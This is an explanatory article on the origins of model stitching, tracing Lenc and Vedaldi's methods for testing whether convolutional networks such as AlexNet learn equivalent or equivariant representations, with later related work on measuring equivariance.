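# The origins of model stitching: testing whether convolutional networks learn equivalent representations

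## What would it mean for two image networks to have the same representation?

Model stitching is a technique for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks at some layer, joins the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small learned map (the stitching layer), and checks how well the hybrid performs the original task. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, at the University of Oxford, introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), where they also tested how a network's internal numbers change when the input image is flipped, rotated or rescaled. They posted the paper on 21 November 2014 and presented it in June 2015 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. A much longer journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), came out online in May 2018 and in print in 2019.

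Two networks that classify photographs can be about equally accurate while the numbers inside them look nothing alike. They might be extracting the same information from each picture and encoding it differently, or they might be doing different things that happen to produce similar accuracy. Model stitching is meant to tell these cases apart, which requires a definition of "the same" that depends on how the networks are built.

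### Layers, positions and channels

A convolutional neural network applies a chain of fairly simple operations to an image, which is a grid of pixels with three numbers each (red, green and blue). The first operation slides a bank of small filters across this grid. Each filter is a block of learned numbers, called weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern and small or negative where it does not. The same filter runs at every position, so each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel.

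A layer with 96 filters outputs a stack of 96 maps, one for each channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes this output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channels. The next layer's filters slide over this cube as the first layer's slid over the pixels. Operations with no learned parameters come between the filter banks. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the grid gets coarser in later layers.

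Lenc and Vedaldi ran their first network experiments on AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented in 2012. AlexNet has 60 million weights in eight layers. Five are convolutional, with these sizes:

| Layer | Filter size | Positions in the output | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 96 |
| Conv2 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 256 |
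| Conv3 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 384 |
| Conv4 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 384 |
| Conv5 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 256 |

The other three are fully connected, which means every output number depends on every input number, and the outputs no longer correspond to positions in the image. The last of them produces 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object the network can recognize.

Those 1,000 classes come from an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 edition supplied 1,281,167 labelled training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class) and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. The classes are often hard to tell apart; 120 are dog breeds. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label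 is not the correct one. Random guessing would give 99.9%. The measure is harsh because each photograph has only one official label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. The contest therefore ranked entrants by top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring ones.

An entry that averaged seven AlexNet-type networks won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a turning point for the field. A single AlexNet is less accurate. Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-1 error of 40.7% on the validation images when they average its predictions over ten crops per image. The copy that Lenc and Vedaldi used has a top-1 error of 42.6%, which is the baseline for judging a hybrid with AlexNet's later layers.

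A network's chain of operations can be cut after any layer. If φ is everything up to the cut and ψ is everything after it, the whole network computes ψ(φ(x)) for an image x. The function φ turns the image into a list of numbers, called its features, and ψ turns the features into a label. The network's representation at that layer is the function φ, though "representation" can also mean the features themselves. After Conv3 in AlexNet, each image has 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 features. A network has a representation at every layer, so two networks might have the same representation at one depth and different ones at another.

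### Why number-by-number comparison fails

Comparing two networks weight by weight, or channel by channel, does not show whether they have the same representation, even when they share a design and were trained on the same photographs.

Training starts from random weights, which Krizhevsky and colleagues drew from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. It then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The error is a non-convex function of the weights with many separate low points, so a second run from a different random draw reaches different weights.

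Some of the resulting difference is only in the order of the channels. If two filters in a layer are swapped, and the inputs of the next layer are swapped to match, the network still computes the same function. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) builds on this fact, which holds for any hidden layer of a standard network as long as the order of the inputs and final outputs stays fixed. A layer of 96 channels has 96! possible orders, a number with 150 digits. AlexNet is a partial exception, because a normalisation step after its first two layers makes neighbouring channels compete, so reordering them after training would change what the network computes. But chance still determined which filters ended up next to each other. Channel 17 of one network therefore has no special connection with channel 17 of another.

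The scale of a unit's activations is arbitrary too. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists such changes for networks with one hidden layer. Besides reordering and rescaling, a network with more units than it needs allows one unit's contribution to be split among duplicates, or groups of units to be added whose effects cancel out.

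Not every difference is this harmless, though. Theiss and colleagues also trained tiny networks, with just two hidden units, to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Different random starts led to six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. The two families compute different functions of the input, and no relabelling of units turns one function into the other. Such a small problem gives little evidence of how often this happens in AlexNet, but it shows that success on the same task doesn't guarantee the same internal workings.

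Krizhevsky and colleagues, however, had found similarities between runs when they split AlexNet across two graphics processors with limited communication between them. The first-layer filters on one processor were mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other responded to particular colours. This division appeared on every run, whatever the random start, though which processor got which kind of filter varied. So at least in the first layer, separate runs seem to learn similar filters in a different arrangement.

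### A two-channel example

Suppose the early part of network A reduces a picture to two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and its later part outputs "cat" whenever a₁ exceeds a₂ by more than 1.5. For a photograph with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the difference is 2, so the output is "cat".

Network B computes the same two features, but in the opposite order and at twice the size, so its features for the same photograph are (2, 6). Its later part adapted to this during training and outputs "cat" whenever the second number exceeds the first by more than 3. Here the difference is 4, so B also outputs "cat". A and B give the same output for every possible picture.

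Now feed A's features straight into B's later part. It receives (3, 1), finds the second number smaller than the first, and does not output "cat". Putting the channels in the right order is not enough either, since (1, 3) has a difference of only 2, short of B's threshold of 3. What works is to swap and double:

b₁ = 0·a₁ + 2·a₂
b₂ = 2·a₁ + 0·a₂

This is multiplication by a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). It converts A's features (3, 1) into (2, 6) and (1, 4) into (8, 2), which are the features B computes for the same two pictures. The same matrix works for every picture. A second matrix, with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), converts B's features back into A's.

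In this case, the difference between the networks is only apparent. Nobody knew whether the same was true of real networks. Lenc and Vedaldi set out to learn whether the differences between separately trained networks are, in the words of the journal version, "substantial or just superficial". If they are superficial, findings about one AlexNet should carry over to another, but if they are substantial, each trained network has to be studied separately.

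### Equivariance, invariance and equivalence

Lenc and Vedaldi treat the comparison of two networks as a close relative of another problem, how one network's features respond to a change in the image. Let g be a geometric transformation such as a mirror flip, and gx the flipped image. A representation φ is equivariant with g if there is a map M_g such that, for every image x,

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x).

Flipping the picture and then computing the features gives about the same result as computing the features and then applying M_g. M_g may depend on the transformation but not on the picture. Suppose one channel detects edges that lean left and another detects edges that lean right. A mirror flip turns each kind of edge into the other, so M_g swaps the two channels and reverses the positions from left to right. Convolutional layers have this property by construction for shifts of the image, because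 they apply the same filters at every position and the responses therefore move with the picture, apart from effects at the borders and from the coarseness of the grid.

Invariance is the special case in which M_g does nothing, so φ(gx) ≈ φ(x). It seems useful for recognising objects, since a flipped cat is still a cat, but it isn't enough by itself, because a function that outputs 7 for every picture is invariant to everything. Strict invariance can also remove too much information. If shrinking a picture slightly never changes its features, the picture can be shrunk repeatedly to a single pixel and still have the features of the original. The right amount of invariance depends on the task, since a program that names the cat can ignore where it is in the frame, but a program that draws a box around it can't. Equivariance is a weaker requirement that lets the features change, provided they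 change in a predictable way.

For equivalence, keep the image fixed and change the network. Given two representations φ and φ′, look for a map E such that, for every image x,

φ′(x) ≈ E φ(x).

The matrix that swaps and doubles is an example of such an E. The formula requires a map only from φ to φ′, a relation the journal version calls "covering". Two representations are equivalent when suitable maps exist in both directions.

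### Why the map has to be simple

As they stand, these definitions are nearly empty. Suppose φ is invertible, meaning that the features determine the image completely. Then a map from φ to φ′ always exists:

E = φ′ ∘ φ⁻¹.

The map first applies φ⁻¹, which rebuilds the picture from the first network's features, and then runs the second network, φ′, on the rebuilt picture. It succeeds because it contains the whole second network. The same construction gives M_g = φ ∘ g ∘ φ⁻¹ for equivariance, which rebuilds the picture, flips it, and recomputes the features. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the "features" are the raw pixels and φ is trivially invertible. A map therefore exists from the pixels to any layer of any network, even one with random weights, but nobody would conclude that pixels and AlexNet's fifth layer are the same representation.

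Lenc and Vedaldi therefore care more about the form of the map than its existence, and they require it to be simple. They usually choose an affine map, which multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Suppose a third network has features a₁ and a₂ + a₁². It carries the same information as A, since subtracting the square of its first feature from its second gives back a₂. But no affine map produces its features from A's. If a₂ stays at 0 while a₁ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the new second feature goes from 0 to 1 to 4, whereas an affine map always turns equal steps into equal steps. So by the affine standard, the two networks have different representations.

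The definition of equivalence allows affine maps, rather than a stricter or looser class, mainly because whatever uses the features next is usually linear itself, either a linear classifier or the next bank of filters. That next step can directly use information that an affine map can extract, but information that requires a more complicated function needs further processing first. An affine map also adds no new kind of computation to a hybrid network. Lenc and Vedaldi mostly take a convolutional layer's features just before the ReLU, where they are the direct output of a filter bank. Since two successive matrix multiplications are equivalent to one, the map can be folded into those filters, leaving an ordinary convolutional layer.

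Choosing which maps to allow is still a judgment, and it determines which networks count as the same. If only reordering were allowed, A and B would count as different, even though they agree on every picture. Affine maps can mix channels as well as reorder and rescale them, so a network that computes a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ counts as equivalent to A, even though neither of its channels matches either of A's.

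## How can a map between two sets of features be learned from data?

Lenc and Vedaldi estimated the map M_g from examples because nobody can read it directly from a trained network's weights. They computed the features of many photographs and their transformed copies, then searched for a single affine map that turns each photograph's features into those of its copy. The same procedure yields a map between two networks if another network's features for the same photographs replace the features of the copies.

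Given photographs x₁, …, xₙ, the best matrix A and constant vector b are the ones that minimise

E(A, b) = λR(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(φ(gxᵢ), Aφ(xᵢ) + b).

Inside the sum, φ(gxᵢ) is the target and Aφ(xᵢ) + b is the prediction. The function ℓ measures the distance between them, usually as the sum of squared differences, so the second term is the average prediction error. R(A) is a regulariser, a penalty on unwanted kinds of matrices, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The test for equivalence replaces the target φ(gxᵢ) with φ′(xᵢ), the other network's features.

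### Why the matrix needs restrictions

With d features, A has d² entries, or about 4.2 billion for AlexNet's Conv3. Each row of A predicts one output feature as a weighted sum of all the inputs, so fitting each row is a separate regression problem. When a row has more weights than there are training photographs, many sets of weights fit every photograph exactly. Most of them overfit, meaning that they fit coincidences in the training set and predict badly on new images.

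The usual remedy is ridge regression, in which R(A) is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A, written ‖A‖²_F. This discourages large weights, but it tends to produce many small weights rather than a few big ones and almost never sets any to exactly zero. It suits this problem poorly because, if a flip only reorders the features, each row of the correct A contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Lenc and Vedaldi found the ridge penalty inadequate and added two constraints that force most of the entries to zero.

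One constraint caps the number of inputs that may contribute to each output:

R_k(A) = ‖A‖²_F if every row has at most k non-zero entries, and +∞ otherwise.

The infinite penalty rules out any matrix that exceeds the cap. With k = 1, each output is a rescaled copy of one input plus a constant, while k = 5 allows each output to combine up to five inputs.

The other constraint limits where those inputs may come from. Convolutional features are local, so the features at one position of the transformed image should depend only on the corresponding part of the original. For each output position, Lenc and Vedaldi undo the transformation to find the matching point in the original image, then set to zero every weight outside the m-by-m block of feature positions nearest to that point. For a left-right flip, features at the far left of the flipped image can depend only on features at the far right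 of the original. All channels within the block remain available, and k limits how many of these inputs are used.

### A trial on hand-made features

Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a representation that Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed by hand in 2005. HOG was standard in computer vision before deep networks replaced it. It divides an image into small square cells, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and records how much of the brightness change in each cell runs in each direction. It then normalises each cell's histogram against those of neighbouring cells, so changes in lighting have little effect. According to *HOG features*, a tutorial for VLFeat, the software library that Lenc and Vedaldi cite, the default version produces 31 numbers per cell.

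HOG is a good test case because the correct map is sometimes known in advance. Flipping an image left to right only reorders the cells and the directions within each cell, and the map for a 180° rotation is also exact. The map for a 90° rotation is only approximate, because most versions of HOG sort directions into nine bins of 20° each, and a quarter turn shifts the directions by four and a half bins.

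For each rotation or change of scale, Lenc and Vedaldi used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to learn a map and another 1,000 to test it. The map predicted a 5-by-5 array of cells from a 9-by-9 array, which included a margin because rotating an image brings in material from outside the smaller square. They measured error with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the numbers and suits histograms better than ordinary distance.

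They put the size of the matrix at about 1 million coefficients. At 31 numbers per cell, each output has 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 possible inputs, and 1,000 photographs cannot pin down 2,511 weights (the whole matrix would then have nearer 2 million entries, so their figure looks like a rough one). They compared three ways of fitting it:

- Least squares, with no regulariser, overfitted badly.
- Ridge regression did much better.
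- Forward selection, which enforces the cap of k inputs per output, easily beat ridge regression.

Forward selection builds each row one input at a time. Lenc and Vedaldi used the toolbox described in *SpaSM* (Sjöstrand, Clemmensen and colleagues, 2018) for it. The algorithm starts with no inputs and adds the input that correlates most strongly with the current prediction's error. It then refits all the chosen weights by least squares and repeats. Because this greedy method never drops an input once chosen, it can miss the best set of k inputs.

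Forward selection still gave the lowest error, with k = 5. Only 0.2% of the coefficients were then non-zero, or 5 out of 2,511 for each output. Copying features from one place to another takes only one input per output, but the cells of a rotated grid generally fall between the original cells, so estimating their values requires combining several inputs. For the 180° rotation, forward selection recovered the exact reordering, with zero error. Least squares and ridge regression did not, even though that reordering was among their possible solutions.

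Searching every input for every output is slow, however, because the number of possible coefficients grows with the fourth power of the array's width. For a 9-by-9 array with k = 5, learning the map took 281 seconds without the neighbourhood limit and 13 seconds with m = 3. For a 3-by-3 array, the limit only reduced the time from 1.7 seconds to 1.2.

The limit also improved accuracy. When Lenc and Vedaldi repeated the experiment for a 45° rotation on a larger array, all three fitting methods did about equally well when m was at most 3. Most of the trouble with least squares had evidently come from distant, irrelevant cells. Forward selection with k = 5 and m = 3 still worked best.

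A low prediction error is only useful if the predicted features can replace the real ones. To check this, Lenc and Vedaldi trained a linear classifier to tell cat faces from dog faces, using the HOG features of 400 images. They then rotated or rescaled 1,000 test images by increasing amounts. The classifier's accuracy fell quickly, especially under rotation. But when they passed the features through the learned map before classifying them, accuracy stayed almost the same as on the original images, at every angle and scale they tried.

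So for HOG, features that were numerically close to the target were also usable. This is likely with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·φ(x). An error e in the features changes that sum by w·e, which is at most the length of w times the length of e in size, so small errors have a limited effect. In a deep network, a small error can grow as it passes through the many operations in the later layers.

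### Training the map on the task

A map can have a smaller squared error than another and still lead to the wrong classification. Consider the two-feature network A from earlier, whose threshold for "cat" is a difference of 1.5, and the photograph with features (3, 1). Suppose one map produces (4, 2), with a squared error of 2, and another produces (2.7, 1.3), with a squared error of only 0.18. The network still classifies the photograph as "cat" with the first map, because the difference is 2, but not with the second, because the difference is 1.4.

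Lenc and Vedaldi therefore proposed judging the map by whether the rest of the network can still do its job. With ψ again standing for the layers after the cut, and yᵢ for the correct label of photograph xᵢ, the new objective is

E(A, b) = λR(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ψ(Aφ(g⁻¹xᵢ) + b)).

Here ℓ is the classification loss that trained the network. A photograph first undergoes the inverse transformation g⁻¹. The early layers then compute its features, the map corrects them, and the later layers produce a label. Training adjusts the map to make that label correct while the weights of φ and ψ stay frozen, so any recovery in accuracy must come from the map.

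*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) later named the two approaches direct matching and task-loss matching. Direct matching fits the map so that its output is numerically close to the target features, and it needs only pairs of feature vectors. Task-loss matching fits the map so that the whole network does well on the task. This requires labels and the network's later layers, but no one has to decide in advance which errors in the features matter.

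### Upside-down photographs in AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi compared direct matching and task-loss matching on AlexNet, using photographs flipped upside down, which the network had not been trained on. The flip raised its top-1 error from 43% to about 75%. They then inserted a learned map after each of the five convolutional layers in turn, just before the ReLU, and measured how much of the lost accuracy the map recovered. They used forward selection with several values of k and m for direct matching, and trained a small bank of filters by gradient descent for task-loss matching.

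Every method did much better than no correction, and some recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. An affine map can therefore undo a vertical flip inside a deep network, though less completely in the later layers.

For Conv1 and Conv2, direct matching worked better than task-loss matching. It reached about the same classification error from fewer training images, and its features were closer to the targets. According to the journal version, it needed fewer images because its solver works on all the examples together, whereas gradient descent takes many small steps. The best setting was m = 3 and k = 25, so AlexNet's features needed more inputs per output than HOG's did.

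From Conv3 onward, task-loss matching reached a much lower classification error than direct matching, even though direct matching produced features significantly closer to the targets. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that feature reconstruction "is not always predictive of classification performance".

Forward selection could use at most 25 inputs per output, out of 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 candidates at Conv3, while the task-trained filters had no such cap. Part of the gap in classification error might therefore come from the cap rather than the objective. But the cap can't explain the main finding, because the capped map came closer to the target features than the task-trained map did.

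Another possible explanation is that direct matching penalized differences that don't affect later layers. If the target is −4 and the map produces −1, the squared error is 9, but the ReLU turns both numbers into 0, so the next layer receives the same input. In the 2018 journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi tested this by keeping the map before the ReLU but measuring the distance after it. They ran two frozen copies of the network, one on each version of the photograph, and trained the map by gradient descent to reduce this distance.

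This did slightly better than forward selection at classification and slightly worse than task-loss matching. Lenc and Vedaldi note that the new map may have benefited from more training data, so the improvement might not come from ignoring the negatives. The size of the original gap is also unclear. They call the error of task-loss matching "much lower" than that of forward selection, yet they describe the new method as only slightly different from each, and they plot these results as curves without listing the values. But their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact gap, because distance was a poor guide to classification error both before and after the ReLU. They therefore treat it only as a proxy.

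A better distance might still work. Squared distance gives an error of 1 the same weight in a channel that barely varies as in one that varies by hundreds. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks*, Lenc (2018) suggests trying the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the channels vary and how they correlate, but he did not test it.

The same problem has appeared in more recent work on other kinds of network. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares two ways of training a stitch between large vision models without labels: matching the features at the join, or matching them at the end of the network. Both leave the features at the join about equally close to their targets, but matching at the end consistently gives better classification.

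Direct matching can still be good enough, particularly when running the later layers takes a lot of computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used it to fit affine maps between language models of different sizes, because training on next-word prediction would have required computing gradients through half of each model. The results depended on the pair of models. Stitching the small version of GPT-2 into the medium one gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), about the same as the small model's own 3.07, while the intact medium model scored 2.77. Stitching a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 9-billion-parameter one gave a loss of 3.28, much worse than the smaller model's 2.52.

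Task-loss matching has its own weakness as a measure of similarity. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that a map trained only for accuracy can achieve it by producing features unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

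## How do a network's features change when the image is flipped, rotated or rescaled?

To study AlexNet, Lenc and Vedaldi built the map M_g into the network as an extra layer, which they call a transformation layer. It first moves features to new positions and then mixes channels, and it has far fewer weights to learn than a full matrix.

### The transformation layer

Suppose the network receives a photograph flipped upside down and the transformation layer sits after Conv3. The early layers compute 384 channels on a 13-by-13 grid. The first step reverses the order of the grid's rows, which moves each feature to its position in the upright photograph and keeps it in the same channel. This step has no learned parameters, because the flip determines where each feature goes.

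Other transformations often send a feature to a point between grid positions. The 2015 version of the layer rounds this point to the nearest position, while the 2018 version divides the feature among the four nearest positions, giving closer positions larger shares.

The second step applies one learned filter for each output channel. Each filter covers an m-by-m block of positions across all the input channels and adds a constant. This step is necessary because a flip changes which channels respond as well as where they respond.

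In *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition*, Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues (2020) prove that after any affine change to an image other than a shift (rotations, reflections, rescalings and shears), moving features to new positions cannot restore the original features unless those features were already invariant. They give the example of a network with one channel for the letter W and another for the letter M. Turning a picture of a W by 180° makes the M channel respond, and no rearrangement of positions can move that response to the W channel.

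The same filter bank works at every position because an affine change acts uniformly across the image. A quarter turn makes every vertical edge horizontal, whether it is in a corner or in the middle. Once the first step has dealt with position, the same channel correction is right everywhere, apart from small errors due to the coarseness of the grid. A fisheye distortion would need filters that vary from place to place, because it bends edges near the border more than those in the centre.

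At Conv3, sharing the filters reduces the number of weights from 4.2 billion for an unrestricted matrix to 1.3 million for a bank of 384 filters of size 3 × 3 × 384.

Task-loss matching trains the filter bank while the rest of the network stays frozen. According to Lenc's thesis, the filters start as the identity, which copies every channel unchanged. The initial mapping therefore only rearranges the features, and training adds any mixing of channels that reduces the task loss.

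### What the map recovers at each layer of AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi tested four transformations, inserting the layer at each of the five convolutional layers in turn. On ordinary photographs, the intact network has a top-1 error of 43%. These are the errors on transformed photographs, in per cent:

| Transformation layer at | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
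| None | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| Conv1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| Conv2 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| Conv3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Conv4 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Conv5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

A horizontal flip, which swaps left and right, barely affects AlexNet, and the learned map makes almost no difference. If an extra trainable layer improved accuracy by itself, it should do so in this column too, so the large gains in the other columns probably come from undoing the transformation.

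For the vertical flip, a map at Conv1 removes all of the added error, and a map at Conv5 removes about three quarters of it. The pattern for the 90° rotation is similar, with an error of 44% after correction at Conv1 and 53% at Conv5. Lenc and Vedaldi found angles between 0° and 90° slightly harder to correct, which they attributed to interpolation between grid positions and effects at the image border.

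AlexNet's early layers therefore keep nearly all the information needed to recognise an upside-down photograph, but in an arrangement that the later layers cannot use. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that the correction is less complete in deeper layers because their features are more specialised, and AlexNet was not trained on upside-down photographs.

### Counting invariant channels

The learned filters also show which channels a transformation leaves unchanged. If a channel is invariant, its own value best predicts its corrected value, so its filter should put nearly all its weight on that channel. Lenc and Vedaldi score each channel by treating its filter as a vector and dividing the vector's length by its length after the channel's weight on itself is set to zero. A filter with a weight of 3 on its own channel and other weights that form a vector of length 1 scores √10, or about 3.2, while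 a filter with no weight on its own channel scores 1.

No channel is perfectly invariant, so the count needs a cutoff. Lenc and Vedaldi take the p channels with the highest scores and replace their filters with scaled copies of the identity, which means that each of these channels may be multiplied by a constant but receives nothing from the others. They then classify the transformed photographs again. The number of invariant channels is the largest p for which performance is no more than 5% worse than with the full learned map. As percentages of all the channels in a layer, the results are:

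| Layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 99.0 | 43.8 |
| Conv2 | 51.2 | 17.6 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Conv3 | 62.0 | 34.4 | 76.8 | 31.3 |
| Conv4 | 89.3 | 32.3 | 98.4 | 26.3 |
| Conv5 | 99.6 | 18.4 | 98.4 | 21.9 |

At Conv5, 255 of the 256 channels are invariant to a horizontal flip, but only 47 are invariant to a vertical one. The architecture treats both flips alike, so the difference must come from training. Mirror images are common in photographs and in the altered copies added to training sets (data augmentation), whereas upside-down scenes are rare. The journal version concludes that equivariance turns into invariance for transformations that occur in the training data, especially in deeper layers.

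However, invariance does not always increase with depth. Conv1 has a higher percentage of invariant channels than Conv2 for all four transformations. Lenc and Vedaldi explain that the pooling between two layers may not be invariant, even when the first layer's channels are.

The count may also be biased. If the later layers hardly use a channel, training probably won't change its filter much. Since the filters start as the identity, such a channel would get a high score whether or not it was invariant.

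### A discrepancy about rescaling

In Lenc and Vedaldi's error table, a learned map does better than leaving the features unchanged when the image is rescaled, but not when it is flipped horizontally. Rescaling to about 71% of the original width and height (half the area) raises the error to 61%, and the learned map lowers it to 45% at Conv1 and 50% at Conv5. Yet Lenc and Vedaldi write in the same paper that the map is no better in either case, because the network has already learned to be invariant to both changes. The same sentence appears in the 2018 journal version and in Lenc's thesis.

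The journal version suggests a partial explanation, though it doesn't mention the discrepancy. It measures the network's error with the full map and with the rearrangement step alone. If rearrangement alone does as well, the channels must already be invariant. Lenc and Vedaldi report "a certain degree of scale invariance" of this kind at Conv5 in AlexNet. They add that this may be why object detectors of the time worked well, since those detectors rescaled the grid of features to fit objects of different sizes without correcting the channels.

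So "leaving the features unchanged" may have meant moving the features into place without mixing the channels. The channel counts fit this reading at Conv4 and Conv5, where over 98% of channels are invariant to rescaling. Most of the improvement at Conv5 would then come from moving the features.

This reading is harder to defend for the early layers. Rearrangement alone made the network significantly worse there, and Lenc and Vedaldi call these layers "anti-invariant". Yet 95 of the 96 channels at Conv1 count as invariant to rescaling. Both findings could be right, because the count allows for multiplying each channel by a constant, which rearrangement alone doesn't do. But the journal version shows the effect of rearrangement only as curves, so it's unclear how much each step contributes to the 16-point improvement at Conv1. Taken literally, the sentence is still wrong about rescaling, since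 shrinking the photographs lowers an uncorrected AlexNet's accuracy by 18 points.

### VGG-16, ResNet-50 and spatial resolution

In 2018, Lenc and Vedaldi repeated the tests on two networks with lower error rates, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3-by-3 filters, and a top-1 error of 28.5%. ResNet-50 is even deeper, has a top-1 error of 24.6%, and adds the input of each group of layers to the group's output.

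The early layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were as easy to correct as AlexNet's. In the late layers, the correction worked better for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet or VGG-16. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to spatial resolution. AlexNet and VGG-16 end in three fully connected layers, where the transformation layer can only mix channels because there are no positions to rearrange. ResNet-50 keeps a 7-by-7 grid until just before its final classifier.

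The explanation is plausible, but the three networks also differ in depth, accuracy and layer connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. A cleaner test would vary the grid size within a single architecture.

In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi also checked the map visually, using an existing method to reconstruct pictures from AlexNet's features after applying the map. The full map always gave a better reconstruction of the transformed photograph than rearrangement alone, so a correct map needs both steps.

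Equivariant maps can also save computation. To estimate how far a cat's head is tilted, a program can rotate the photograph to every candidate angle and compute the features each time. With equivariant maps, it computes the features once and applies a learned map for each angle. This was up to 22 times faster with HOG and 9 to 12 times faster with AlexNet's features, usually with a small loss of accuracy. With Conv5 features, for example, the average error rose from 10.1° to 13.4°, compared with 23.8° for always guessing the same angle.

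### Must an equivariant network be equivariant at every layer?

AlexNet's early layers are nearly equivariant to vertical flips, although the network as a whole handles such flips badly. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) ask whether a network that is equivariant as a whole can still have layers that are not.

A network's layers need not be equivariant, even if its output stays the same when the input is transformed. Their counterexample is a network with two inputs. Its first layer outputs the first input, and its second layer multiplies that by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it. But the swap replaces the hidden feature with the second input, which no map can compute from the first. This network is degenerate and easy to rewrite with equivariant layers. In a more natural case they describe, an important feature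 always appears in several orientations in the same image. A network can then classify correctly by detecting only one of those orientations, in which case its layers won't be equivariant.

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on data where an image and its mirror image are equally likely are close to equivariant at every layer. To test this, they mirror all of a network's filters, reorder the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and average the result with the original weights. If each filter is symmetric or has a mirrored counterpart in its layer, averaging should do little damage.

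Bökman and Kahl trained versions of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. After averaging, the networks lost 4.0% of their accuracy when training included mirrored images and 5.0% when it did not. The loss was only 0.2% when training also penalised any difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. For two versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points. Bökman and Kahl cite a drop of 20 points for averaging two separately trained copies.

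This test supports the conjecture for horizontal flips, the only transformation it covered. It's a stricter test than the transformation layer because it allows only reordering of channels and applies to all layers at once.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the map M_g exists at each layer for some networks. It assumes that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they differ by harmless changes, such as reordering the hidden units. If mirroring the image never affects a network's output, then mirroring all the first-layer filters gives a second set of weights that computes the same function. By the assumption, the two sets differ only by a harmless change, and that change is the layer's M_g. The theorem doesn't cover networks with inactive units like the one in the counterexample.

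Mathematicians have proved the assumption for fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid. It is still an open problem for ReLU, which AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all use.

### Measuring equivariance without fitting a map

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, object that Lenc and Vedaldi's method requires an optimisation, covers only affine maps and gives results that are hard to interpret. The optimisation is a real drawback, since every combination of layer and transformation needs its own training run. Quiroga and colleagues instead measure how much each activation varies as the input is transformed. This requires no training, but it detects only invariance. With this measure, they found that a network's internal invariance hardly depends on its random starting weights but does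 depend on the dataset and the transformation.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) provides evidence for the second objection. They took features that were exactly equivariant to rotation and added squared combinations of them. The new features still determined their rotated versions exactly, but no matrix could describe the relation. The best affine map left an error of about 0.7, on a scale where randomly mismatched pairs give about 1. An affine test can therefore make an equivariant representation look far from equivariant. How much this matters depends on the question being asked, since Lenc and Vedaldi deliberately restricted themselves to simple maps.

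Several newer measures avoid fitting a map:

- Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, calculate how sensitive a network is to extremely small transformations, and divide the total error among its layers.
- Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, look for spatial patterns in the original features that correlate with patterns in the transformed features. A high correlation counts as equivariance, and if the patterns themselves are also the same, it counts as invariance.
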